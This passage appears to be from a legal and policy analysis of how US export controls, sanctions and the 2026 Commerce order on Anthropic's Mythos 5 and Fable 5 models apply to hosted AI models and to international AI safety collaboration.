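Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that partly lifted the requirement. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but the letter did not mention Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of institutions at any time.

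Before the government lifted the remaining controls, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

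Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that exports of the models, including deemed exports, no longer required a license. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. It also promised the government earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and more joint research.

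In a public post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the withdrawal on BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. In withdrawing the order, Commerce did not concede that it had lacked the power to issue it, so it could use the same legal theory again if it judged that another model presented a greater risk.

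### The government's legal argument

Commerce did not publish a legal defense of the order, but the letters imply an argument with three premises:

1. An AI model is technology, and so an item that the EAR cover.
2. Letting a foreign person use the model releases or otherwise exports it.
3. Section 4817(b)(1) and section 744.22(b) allow Commerce to require a license for such exports anywhere in the world.

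The premise about technology is fairly strong if "model" means the weights. Anthropic keeps the weights in the United States and has not published them, and Rozenshtein considers them the clearest fit for export control. The government could restrict sending them abroad without deciding whether they are technology or software.

To restrict deemed exports, Commerce would have to show that the weights are technology, since they are not source code in the ordinary sense. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify any item that the models are necessary to develop, produce or use. Commerce could answer that the weights are necessary to use the model itself, but that is rather circular. It could also answer that they are necessary to produce hacking tools that the model can write, but that depends on what a user asks the model to do.

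### Does using a model release it?

The premise about access is much weaker. The operative sentence of the June 12 letter covers exports of "the Mythos or Fable models" and does not mention questions, answers or APIs, so it could be read as a control on the weights alone. The June 26 letter makes that reading difficult, because Commerce evidently regarded giving access as exporting. Lutnick found that safeguards were in place for trusted partners to "access" Mythos 5, and then told Anthropic that exporting the model to them no longer required a license.

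BIS had taken a different position in an advisory opinion on cloud companies that let customers run programs on the provider's computers over the internet (BIS 2009). It concluded that this service was not subject to the EAR because the provider did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If this reasoning applies to hosted AI, Anthropic did not need to know which of its users were foreign.

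In January 2011, BIS issued a second opinion, listed in its *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", on foreign network administrators who work for a cloud company and might see customers' controlled data. BIS concluded that the company was not the exporter of that data and did not need a deemed-export license for the administrators. The opposite answer would have been hard to apply. Burns (2011) pointed out on an export law blog that foreign administrators of ordinary internet servers could also read controlled data passing through them.

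The closest precedent for a hosted AI model is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It concerned users who sent data to applications on a US server and received the processed results without downloading the applications. BIS found that no software was exported, so even foreign government users could run certain restricted encryption programs without a license. But it also wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context".

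BIS did not explain that remark, and it gives the government some room to argue. Under a similar qualification in the 2009 opinion, unpublished manuals or technical advice that a cloud company gives a customer on using its service are subject to the EAR, even though the computing service is not. The customers in that opinion also supplied their own programs and data, whereas an AI model can give its users knowledge they did not have. The opinions therefore support treating the use of a model as a service, but they do not clearly protect everything the model might output.

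The three opinions are also only advice on particular facts, as BIS warned in 2009, and the agency can change its mind. But all three were still on BIS's website when Commerce sent the June 12 letter, and Mayer Brown reports that industry has relied on them widely. Companies had no reason to expect BIS to abandon this position in a private letter that took effect immediately.

The treatment of object code also weakens the government's position. Giving a foreign employee in California a compiled program is not a deemed export, and someone who uses a hosted model receives even less, because they get no copy of the model. This comparison is less helpful for users abroad, because the exclusion for object code applies only inside the United States. For those users, the better argument is that the model never leaves Anthropic's servers.

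### Distillation

The government could reply that a user can copy many of a model's abilities without receiving its weights. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them.

Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to rely on this argument and notes that Anthropic has often warned about the risk it describes. Anthropic has accused foreign labs such as DeepSeek of using systematic questioning to extract capabilities from its models. Anthropic would therefore find it awkward to argue that a model's answers reveal nothing of value about the model.

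Even so, distillation is a poor reason to treat every use of a model as a release. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. BIS has not treated sharing object code with a foreign employee as a deemed export, even though the employee might be able to reconstruct the source code.

The risk of distillation also depends on how much someone uses the model. A foreign lawyer who asks it to draft a contract does not collect enough answers to copy it, and neither does a safety researcher who sends it a few hundred test questions. Distillation might justify restricting users who collect answers in bulk, but it does not justify requiring Anthropic to get a license to answer a single question.

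Policymakers still have good reason to worry about access. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". A foreign intelligence service that can use a model to find software flaws gets much of the benefit of owning the model. But the EAR define an export by the movement or disclosure of an item, and a security risk does not by itself make a service an export.

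### Could a single answer be an export?

Rozenshtein suggests a theory that avoids some of these difficulties by looking at the answer instead of the model. If an answer contains information necessary to develop or use an item that the EAR cover, such as a tool for conducting cyberattacks, the answer may itself be technology. The user clearly receives the answer, so the government would not have to claim that using a model reveals its weights.

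This theory is the most plausible way to apply export control to a hosted model. An engineer who emails unpublished instructions for producing a listed toxin to someone in Beijing is exporting technology. It would be strange if the engineer's company could freely send the same instructions by having a model write them. The theory also fits BIS's 2014 remark that cloud services may involve an export of technology.

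It would not cover every dangerous answer, because some only repeat published information. A company might also deny being the exporter. In 2009, BIS advised that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a customer exports data produced with the provider's computers, because the customer gets the primary benefit. That advice fits an AI company less well, since the company designs and controls the system that writes the answer.

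The theory has a more basic problem as a defense of the June order. The Harvard essay notes that the letter named two models, not any kind of answer, and did not specify which controlled items the answers might help someone develop. Most of what people ask a general-purpose model has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. According to Rozenshtein, Commerce could justify blocking all foreign use only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

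A narrower order could have avoided much of this trouble. Commerce could have required a license only for answers that explain how to develop specified attack tools, and left Anthropic to block those answers or restrict who could ask for them. Mayer Brown thinks BIS may only have been trying to address the models' offensive output, without claiming authority over AI models generally. It also suggests BIS could publish technical criteria for models of concern under the temporary 0Y521 classification, so every developer would know what to expect.

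### Can one letter cover the whole world?

Even if access is an export, Commerce needed authority to require a license for it. Section 4817(b)(1) provides some support because it lets Commerce impose interim controls by informing a person that a license is required, as Commerce did in the June 12 letter. Cyber Security News describes this as the provision's first use against a commercially available AI model.

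But the provision applies to technologies that the government has identified as emerging or foundational through an interagency process, which includes public notice and comment. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed this process before the order and, if not, why it believed it could skip it. If Commerce did skip it, section 4817 gives the order little support, because the power to impose an interim control quickly does not obviously allow Commerce to do so without first identifying the technology.

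Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, and does not require a prior public process. BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will be used by or diverted to military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported ability to help with cyberattacks gives such a finding some factual basis.

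The worldwide scope is harder to defend. The order applied to every foreign person, including people in closely allied countries with no apparent connection to military intelligence. The government could argue that limiting the order to a few countries would not work on the internet, because someone in Canada could open an account and pass the answers to a Chinese officer, and Anthropic could not easily tell. But an American customer could do the same, and the order did not require a license for Americans. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

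Treasury's sanctions powers reach services more directly. The Harvard essay notes that US sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. But those powers come from a different statute with its own exemption for informational materials, so Commerce cannot simply adopt Treasury's broader approach to services when it interprets the word "release" in the EAR.

Together, these arguments make the June order look too broad to be lawful. The government had a reasonable case for controlling the weights and a possible case for controlling particular answers, but no good case for requiring a license whenever a foreign person used the models.

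### The bill in Congress and the lawsuit

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over access. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to US goods, software and technology if their use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). It then went to the Senate banking committee and was still pending in Congress on June 30.

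Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have this power. The bill's Senate sponsors hold a similar view, noting in the Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that ECRA does not explicitly address remote access. This evidence is helpful but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency may already have, and one chamber's vote does not change the existing statute.

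The bill might not settle the question for hosted models even if it became law. Its supporters have mainly discussed cloud access to AI chips and other controlled computing equipment. Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, an unofficial summary, describes the Senate version as covering cloud infrastructure services used by foreign persons of concern, such as people and organizations from China. Asking a chatbot a question is probably not an infrastructure service in the way that renting a server is. A British safety researcher also would not be a person of concern under that version merely for being foreign.

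The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips does not settle whether answering a foreign user is an export either. The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security does not mention people who use a finished model over the internet.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington, in a case that might have answered this question. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It relied on Fable 5 to build and run its product, and it called the harm from the shutdown "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding what ECRA and other laws allow. Legion asked the court to strike down the order.

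The court never decided whether access is an export. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The firm said the case had raised wider questions about an agency's power to shut off commercial AI without warning. Those questions remain open, so the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

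### Foreign researchers who test a hosted model

For most foreign researchers, the legal dispute makes little difference unless BIS has sent a letter about the model. A general-purpose model is now probably EAR99, so even if using it counts as an export, the developer normally needs no license for a user in London, Singapore or Beijing. The dispute matters more if the user is on the Entity List, because the developer could then need a license to let that user ask the model a question.

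The table compares three readings of the law. It assumes that the model is EAR99 and that the users are not restricted.

| Situation | Access is only a service | Access exports the model | Some answers are technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A London researcher tests ordinary refusals | No license | No license | No license |
| A Beijing researcher gets unpublished instructions for producing a listed toxin | No license for the access | No license for the model | License needed for the answer |
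| A London researcher tests ordinary refusals on a model covered by a letter like that of June 12 | No license | License needed | No license unless an answer contains technology that the letter covers |

The Beijing case creates a problem for safety research. A researcher who tests whether a model will reveal dangerous knowledge does not know the result in advance. If the model refuses, nobody has exported anything dangerous, but an answer that shows the safeguards failed may itself be controlled technology. On Rozenshtein's theory, the developer could therefore violate the EAR when a legitimate test exposes such a failure.

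A lab can reduce this risk by running the most dangerous tests itself and sending the foreign researcher only the scores. It could also set the system to withhold the full answer and report only whether the model refused. Both make the testing less independent, since the researcher has to trust the lab's grading. But they are better than abandoning the test, and the researcher could still read the answers to most other questions directly.

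### Deeper access for a foreign safety institute

A foreign government's safety institute may need more than the public version of a model. It might ask the California lab to turn off the filters so that it can find out what the model can do without them. It might also want to see the model's internal activity, train it further on the lab's servers, or get help from the lab's engineers. These requests raise different questions even if the institute does all the work through an API.

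If access is only a service, turning off the filters does not change the legal position, because the institute still does not receive a copy of the model. If individual answers can count as technology, the risk increases considerably, because the model will now answer questions that the public version refuses. The lab would need to check before testing whether the tests could produce controlled knowledge and whether it could send that knowledge to the institute's country without a license.

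Access to internal activity comes closer to a release because it can reveal how the model works, which an ordinary answer usually does not. An unpublished manual or an engineer's private advice can itself be technology, as the 2009 opinion shows. Sending the institute the weights is an export on any reading. For a general-purpose model, all of this material is probably EAR99 unless it contains listed knowledge, so the lab could normally share it with an institute in London without a license. The lab should still keep a record of what it shares, because a later letter might restrict the weights but not other kinds of help.

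A letter as broad as the one of June 12 would stop most of this work, whichever reading a court eventually adopts. A company that thinks the order is unlawful still risks criminal and civil penalties if it keeps providing access. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours. A foreign institute in the middle of a test could therefore lose access overnight, as the British institute did, even if its work might help fix the problem that prompted the letter.

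The June 26 exemption reportedly covered only US institutions, so it did not solve this for foreign institutes. A British citizen who worked for an approved US institution could use Mythos 5 again, but a colleague at a government institute in London still could not. The controls and their license requirement ended four days later, but Anthropic had not yet restored its international partners' access to Mythos 5 and was still coordinating with the US government on when to do so.

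## Restricted recipients, uses and services

A harmless item can need a license because of who will receive it or what they will do with it. The California lab can normally explain its refusal training, which is probably EAR99, to foreign researchers without asking BIS. It can't do so freely if the recipient is on the Entity List, works on certain weapons or serves a military intelligence body. Some of these rules also restrict helping such recipients, so they can apply even when the lab sends nothing subject to the EAR.

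### The Entity List

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides which organizations go on the Entity List. It must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organization has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add an organization by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

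Each entry specifies which items need a license and how BIS will review applications. For most listed Chinese AI organizations, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, and BIS usually starts from a presumption of denial. The requirement also applies when the listed organization is only an intermediary or the end user. The California lab therefore can't send its private method to an unlisted university that it knows will pass the method on to a listed one.

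Several well-known Chinese AI organizations have been on the list for years. BIS added the telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019. That October, it added the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The list also includes universities with close ties to the Chinese military, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

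Two additions to the Entity List from 2025 matter more for safety research, and they show that an interest in safety does not keep an organization off the list. In January, BIS listed Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which develops the GLM models. In March, it listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit research institute. BIS linked both to China's military modernization. Zhipu had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. BAAI had helped to organize a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 where Chinese and Western scientists discussed which dangerous AI capabilities nobody should develop.

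DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which also release widely used models, were not among these additions. BIS changes the list several times a year, so a lab should check the current version each time it shares something. The Defense Department keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies and added Tencent to it in January 2025. Being on that list is a warning sign under the military rules described below, but it does not create an export license requirement.

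### Private know-how and published papers

The Entity List restricts EAR99 know-how but not published papers, because its license requirements apply only to items subject to the EAR. If BAAI asks the California lab about refusal training, the lab may send its published paper but generally needs a license to send the unpublished training settings.

The list also restricts sharing information, but not providing help in general. Under the arms regulations (ITAR), helping a foreigner with a weapon can require approval as a "defense service" even if all the information involved is public. The EAR have no equivalent general rule for civilian technology. The listing does not require an American to get a license to spend a month teaching listed researchers from published textbooks, but telling them one sentence about an unpublished result could require one.

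The rules treat public material and private know-how differently because BIS can still keep private know-how from a listed organization. It could not easily stop the organization from reading public material, and a ban on teaching that material would mostly burden the teacher. The distinction can look backward, since a month of teaching may help the organization more than one unpublished setting would.

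### Subsidiaries and other affiliates

For many years, BIS treated a listed company's legally distinct subsidiary as unlisted unless the subsidiary had its own entry, though it warned exporters that items might be diverted to the parent. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and keep buying through it until BIS noticed.

BIS closed this gap in September 2025 with an interim final rule, the Affiliates Rule. It extends the license requirements to any foreign company in which listed organizations together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owns 30 percent of the Beijing lab and another owns 20 percent, the rule covers the lab even though neither company controls it. An exporter who knows that a recipient has a listed owner must find out how large the stake is or get a license.

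The rule was in force for about six weeks. After a trade agreement between the United States and China, BIS suspended it from November 10, 2025 through November 9, 2026. Unless BIS has extended the suspension, the rule has applied again since November 10, 2026. A lab that wants to share private know-how with an affiliate of a listed company should therefore confirm the rule's status first, and it is safer to assume that the rule applies.

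AI startups often have many investors, sometimes including a university, so their ownership can be hard to trace. An academic who wants to discuss an unpublished method with a small Chinese company may have no practical way to learn who owns the company. The problem does not arise with published work, because the rule covers the same items as the Entity List.

### Military and military-intelligence users

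Two more rules depend on what the exporter knows and can apply even to recipients that are not on any list. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge if someone deliberately avoids learning the facts.

Section 744.21, the military end-use rule, covers a broader group of recipients. A military end user can be a country's armed forces or national police, or any organization whose work is meant to support military uses. A civilian university with a missile guidance laboratory might qualify. BIS lists some military end users, but an organization can be one without being listed.

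For Russia and Belarus, this rule covers everything subject to the EAR. For China, it covers only items on a supplementary list, most of which are fairly ordinary. That list doesn't include EAR99 items, so the rule would not normally stop the California lab from explaining its refusal method to a Chinese military end user. The list does include mass-market encryption software, which could matter if a safety tool has encryption built in. In July 2024, BIS proposed extending the rule to all items subject to the EAR, which would include EAR99 safety methods.

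Section 744.22, the military-intelligence rule, covers fewer recipients but more items. The lab needs a license to send anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 know-how, if it knows the item is for a military intelligence body in China or certain other countries. BIS gives China's Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as an example. The Commerce Department based its June 2026 order to Anthropic on a different part of this section, and that order did not depend on what Anthropic knew about any particular user.

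### What US persons may not support

Unlike the rules described so far, Section 744.6 can apply even when no item subject to the EAR is involved. US persons may not give "support" to the development, production or use of nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical and biological weapons without a license, with some differences by country. The section also covers support for military intelligence bodies in China and several other countries. Separate provisions restrict help with making advanced chips in China.

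"Support" includes sending an item not subject to the EAR, helping someone else send it, and performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist the forbidden work. For example, an American engineer might help the Intelligence Bureau train a model to follow its analysts' instructions more reliably, using only published papers and the bureau's own computers. The military-intelligence rule in section 744.22 may not apply because the engineer has sent nothing subject to the EAR, but section 744.6 requires a license for the work.

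A "US person" under section 744.6 is a citizen, permanent resident or protected individual anywhere in the world, a company organized under US law, or anyone in the United States. A Chinese researcher working in California on a visa is therefore a US person, even though she is a foreign person under the deemed-export rule. Her lab may need a license to show her certain technology, and she may need one to help with certain work abroad.

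BIS explained how these rules apply to AI training in May 2025, on the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) summarizes the policy statement, which concerns the training of AI models for companies and other parties headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A license may be necessary if someone knows that the resulting model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and then does one of the following:

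- exports advanced chips to a party that will use them for the training
- transfers chips that are already abroad to someone who will use them for it
- as a US person, provides any support or service that may assist the training

The last category could include safety work, because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is a form of training. A lab can't avoid this category by showing that its contribution made the model safer. A model that reliably obeys its operator is also more useful to an intelligence service, so some alignment methods could help with the work that section 744.6 restricts.

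The knowledge requirement keeps the guidance from covering most collaborations. If the California lab helps a Chinese company make a public chatbot refuse questions about nerve agents, the lab does not know that the model will serve military intelligence merely because a soldier might use it. The lab would have that knowledge if the company said it was preparing a version for the Intelligence Bureau. The case is less clear if the lab has only read news reports of military contracts. It would then have to ask questions, because ignoring the reports could itself count as knowledge.

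Akin Gump also notes that BIS may add foreign parties to the Entity List for training such models even if they have not violated the EAR. A Chinese partner could therefore be added to the list partway through a lawful project, and the California lab would then need a license to keep sharing unpublished EAR99 know-how with it.

### Working on Chinese chips

The May 2025 guidance could also affect engineers who help a Chinese lab directly. In it, BIS presumes that China's most advanced AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, were probably made in violation of US export controls. Under General Prohibition 10, nobody may use or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it.

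If the Beijing lab trains its models on Ascend 910C chips, an American engineer who logs in to fix a failed safety training run may count as using the chips. This could be a problem even if the lab is not on any restricted-party list and every instruction comes from a public manual. Explaining the fix by email is safer because the engineer does not operate the chips, though BIS could argue that detailed help getting them to work counts as servicing them.

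BIS said it would not take enforcement action against people who obtain such a chip solely to analyze its technical capabilities. That would protect a laboratory that takes a chip apart to see how well it performs, but probably not one that runs safety experiments on the chip, because those experiments are meant to study the model.

### Remote computing under section 744.24

A well-funded lab might offer a foreign collaborator computing power for safety experiments. The November 2026 rule created section 744.24 to limit how much computing power Chinese organizations can use through data centers abroad. BIS calls it a logical extension of the existing controls, which already required a license to ship the same chips to Chinese companies.

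*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley Rein, 2026) explains that the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing without fully overturning it. BIS requires a license for the chips when the exporter knows that a data center will use them to provide too much computing power to covered customers, but it has not declared that renting out a computer is an export.

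A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Hong Kong counts as part of China. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore covered, but the Shanghai office of an American company is not. BIS refers to "companies" in its summary of the rule and to any "entity" in its detailed explanation, so a Chinese university or government safety institute should assume that it is covered.

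The threshold is 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The table gives approximate figures for three common chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* reports that the first two may qualify for licensed sale to China itself, under a separate limit of 21,000 TPP per chip.

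| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

TPP measures capacity regardless of how long anyone uses it, so a customer who rents 800 H200s for an afternoon exceeds the threshold, while one who rents 100 for a year stays below it. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together "linked" data centers, meaning those networked to work as a unified whole, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a large job among several buildings.

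In its summary, BIS exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those used by shopping sites and social media, so safety research has no exemption. BIS will review license applications case by case, which is better for applicants than a presumption of denial. A data center that already served covered customers above the threshold must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, if it wants to continue.

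### Lending computing power for safety experiments

Suppose the California lab rents 64 H200s in a Malaysian data center and lets the Beijing lab use them to test refusal training. The Beijing lab wants to train an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of example conversations. Using the same rule of thumb as before, this takes:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

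Running at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, 64 chips would finish in under five hours. Their combined TPP is about 1 million, or 8 percent of the threshold. Most research on refusals, interpretability or monitoring should fall well within the limit.

Larger projects might exceed the limit. For example, testing whether removing weapons knowledge from the training data makes a model safer may require training several models from scratch. Even so, 758 H200s could train a 10-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens in a month, which is enough for a serious study. The limit would mainly affect groups that need to train or test very large models quickly.

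Even a small loan of computing power can put a data center over the threshold if it has other Chinese customers, because the threshold appears to cover all the computing power the center provides to covered customers, not each customer's share. If the Malaysian operator already provides 11.5 million TPP to Chinese companies, the extra 1 million would put it over. The California lab should therefore tell the operator who will use the chips. Hiding the Beijing lab behind an American account would not avoid the rule, which also covers indirect access.

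Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers changes of use after the chips reach Malaysia, whoever has them by then. An operator that bought them for local customers would need a license before using them to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Some operators may decide that even small Chinese projects aren't worth the trouble. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that data centers with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have put related loans on hold.

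The simplest way to lend computing power is to use chips in the United States. Nanos and colleagues observe that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. Section 744.24 covers only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not apply to chips that stay in California. The California lab could lend the Beijing lab the use of more than 758 H200s there without a license under this section, although the same loan in Malaysia might need one. This is a large gap in a rule meant to limit remote access, and Congress could close it with the Remote Access Security Act.

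Section 744.6 still applies wherever the chips are, so the California lab may not lend them for weapons or military-intelligence work. If the Beijing lab is on the Entity List, the California lab also has to keep unpublished software and advice out of the arrangement. BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China similarly requires buyers to screen their remote users and exclude parties restricted under part 744 (Federal Register, 2026), so a listed lab should not be able to rent access to chips it can't buy.

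### Treasury sanctions and informational materials

Treasury's sanctions can be much broader than an Entity List entry. Americans may not deal with anyone on Treasury's main list of blocked parties, or with a company that is at least 50 percent owned by blocked parties. The ban covers services, including private advice that transfers no technology. Treasury also restricts most dealings with some entire countries, such as Iran. Another Treasury list, which includes SenseTime, only bars Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies, so it does not prevent anyone from sharing a safety method.

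Congress limited these powers in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which it strengthened in 1994. The amendment bars the President from using the main sanctions statutes to restrict trade in "information or informational materials", whatever their format. An American may therefore send a published safety paper to a blocked university. The amendment does not limit the EAR, which rest on a different statute, and it does not protect certain information that export law controls for national security or nonproliferation reasons.

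Treasury has long interpreted the amendment to protect works that already exist, but not new works made to order or substantial improvements to existing ones. A finished paper on refusal training is protected, but a private report explaining how a blocked lab should apply the paper to its own model probably is not. Under Treasury's rules on Iran, the exemption also does not cover software subject to the EAR, so unpublished safety code would not qualify.

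### Two disputes over peer review

Editing and peer review fall between publishing an existing work and providing a new service, because they can improve the paper. In September 2003, Treasury told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes many computing journals, that it could publish papers from Iran as submitted. IEEE would need a license to correct an Iranian author's grammar or reorder the paragraphs.

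Treasury changed its position in April 2004 and told the IEEE that its ordinary peer review and copyediting did not need a license. Publishers and writers' groups still sued that September because the ruling left doubt about other kinds of editing and about collaboration with authors. In December 2004, Treasury issued a general license, which people can use without applying, for publishing work with people in Iran, Cuba and Sudan. It allowed substantial editing and joint authorship. It excluded customized consulting that was not a normal part of publishing, and work for those countries' governments, though academic and research institutions did not count as government.

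After BIS put Huawei on the EAR's Entity List in May 2019, the IEEE told its journal editors that Huawei employees could remain on editorial boards but could not review or handle papers. Many Chinese researchers protested, and the China Computer Federation suspended its cooperation with one of the IEEE's societies. The IEEE lifted the restriction on June 2, after the Commerce Department clarified how the rules applied.

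The IEEE's first reading was too cautious, because the manuscript rule in section 734.7 covers reviewers at Huawei as it does any others. The mistake is understandable, since an association could face heavy penalties for wrongly including researchers, while excluding them mostly harms the researchers themselves. AI safety conferences have the same incentive to be too cautious when they receive papers from listed institutions such as BAAI.

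A conference that wants to avoid excluding people unnecessarily should treat the Entity List and Treasury's blocking list separately. An Entity List entry does not prevent the conference from reviewing or publishing a paper. A Treasury block requires more care because it covers services, such as paid registration or travel support, even though the paper itself may be protected.

### An engineer helps a listed lab

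Suppose the Beijing lab is on the Entity List but has no known connection to weapons or military intelligence, and Treasury has not blocked it. An engineer at the California lab wants to help it set up refusal training, starting with a paper that anyone can download.

The engineer may send the paper, explain what it says, and help the Beijing lab follow it with published code and textbook advice. For example, if the training becomes unstable, the engineer can suggest lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model's weights. Many public sources describe this standard remedy. None of this information is subject to the EAR, so the listing does not require a license for it.

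The Beijing lab then asks why its model has started refusing harmless questions. The engineer remembers that the California lab solved the same problem with an unpublished mix of training examples. Describing that mix would probably export EAR99 technology to a listed organization, so the engineer would need a license. Sending a short script written for the occasion would probably require one too, because the script is unpublished software. The engineer's intention to make the model safer does not remove the license requirement.

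Much advice falls between these cases. An experienced engineer may look at the Beijing lab's records and immediately suspect the training examples, without relying on any one paper or company secret. BIS has not explained where general skill ends and unpublished technology begins in AI training. A sensible precaution is for the engineer to give only advice that they could support with a public source, and to keep a record of those sources. This precaution would not bind BIS, but it would help show that the engineer took the limit seriously.

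The table compares this lab with two others. It assumes that the engineer works from California and does not operate any Chinese chips.

| The engineer's help | Lab on the Entity List only | Lab known to serve Chinese military intelligence | Lab blocked by Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails a published paper | No license | License may be needed under section 744.6 | No license |
| Helps install the method using only public information | No license because of the listing | License needed | License needed |
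| Adds unpublished settings or code | License needed | License needed | License needed |

The California lab could share its mix of training examples with the first lab without a license by publishing it. If it wants to keep the mix secret, it has to apply for a license, which BIS would probably refuse for most listed Chinese AI organizations.

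## Government requests outside the licensing rules

The government can punish the California lab for breaking any of the rules described so far. An official can also ask the lab not to share something. The lab can legally refuse, but it may comply because the government has other powers it could use. In September 2026, such a request reportedly kept new American models from the UK's AI Security Institute.

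### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's first letter to Anthropic. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

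- ask whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access

The order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory license or preclearance requirement, so a developer may skip the review. But it also preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore send its June letters.

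The 30 days end when the developer shares the model with trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The order does not mention foreign governments, but if a foreign safety institute counts as a trusted partner, US agencies would get access before it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners. It also warns that a voluntary review could miss important models if major developers decline to take part.

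### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Organizations from the left and right called for its release in September.

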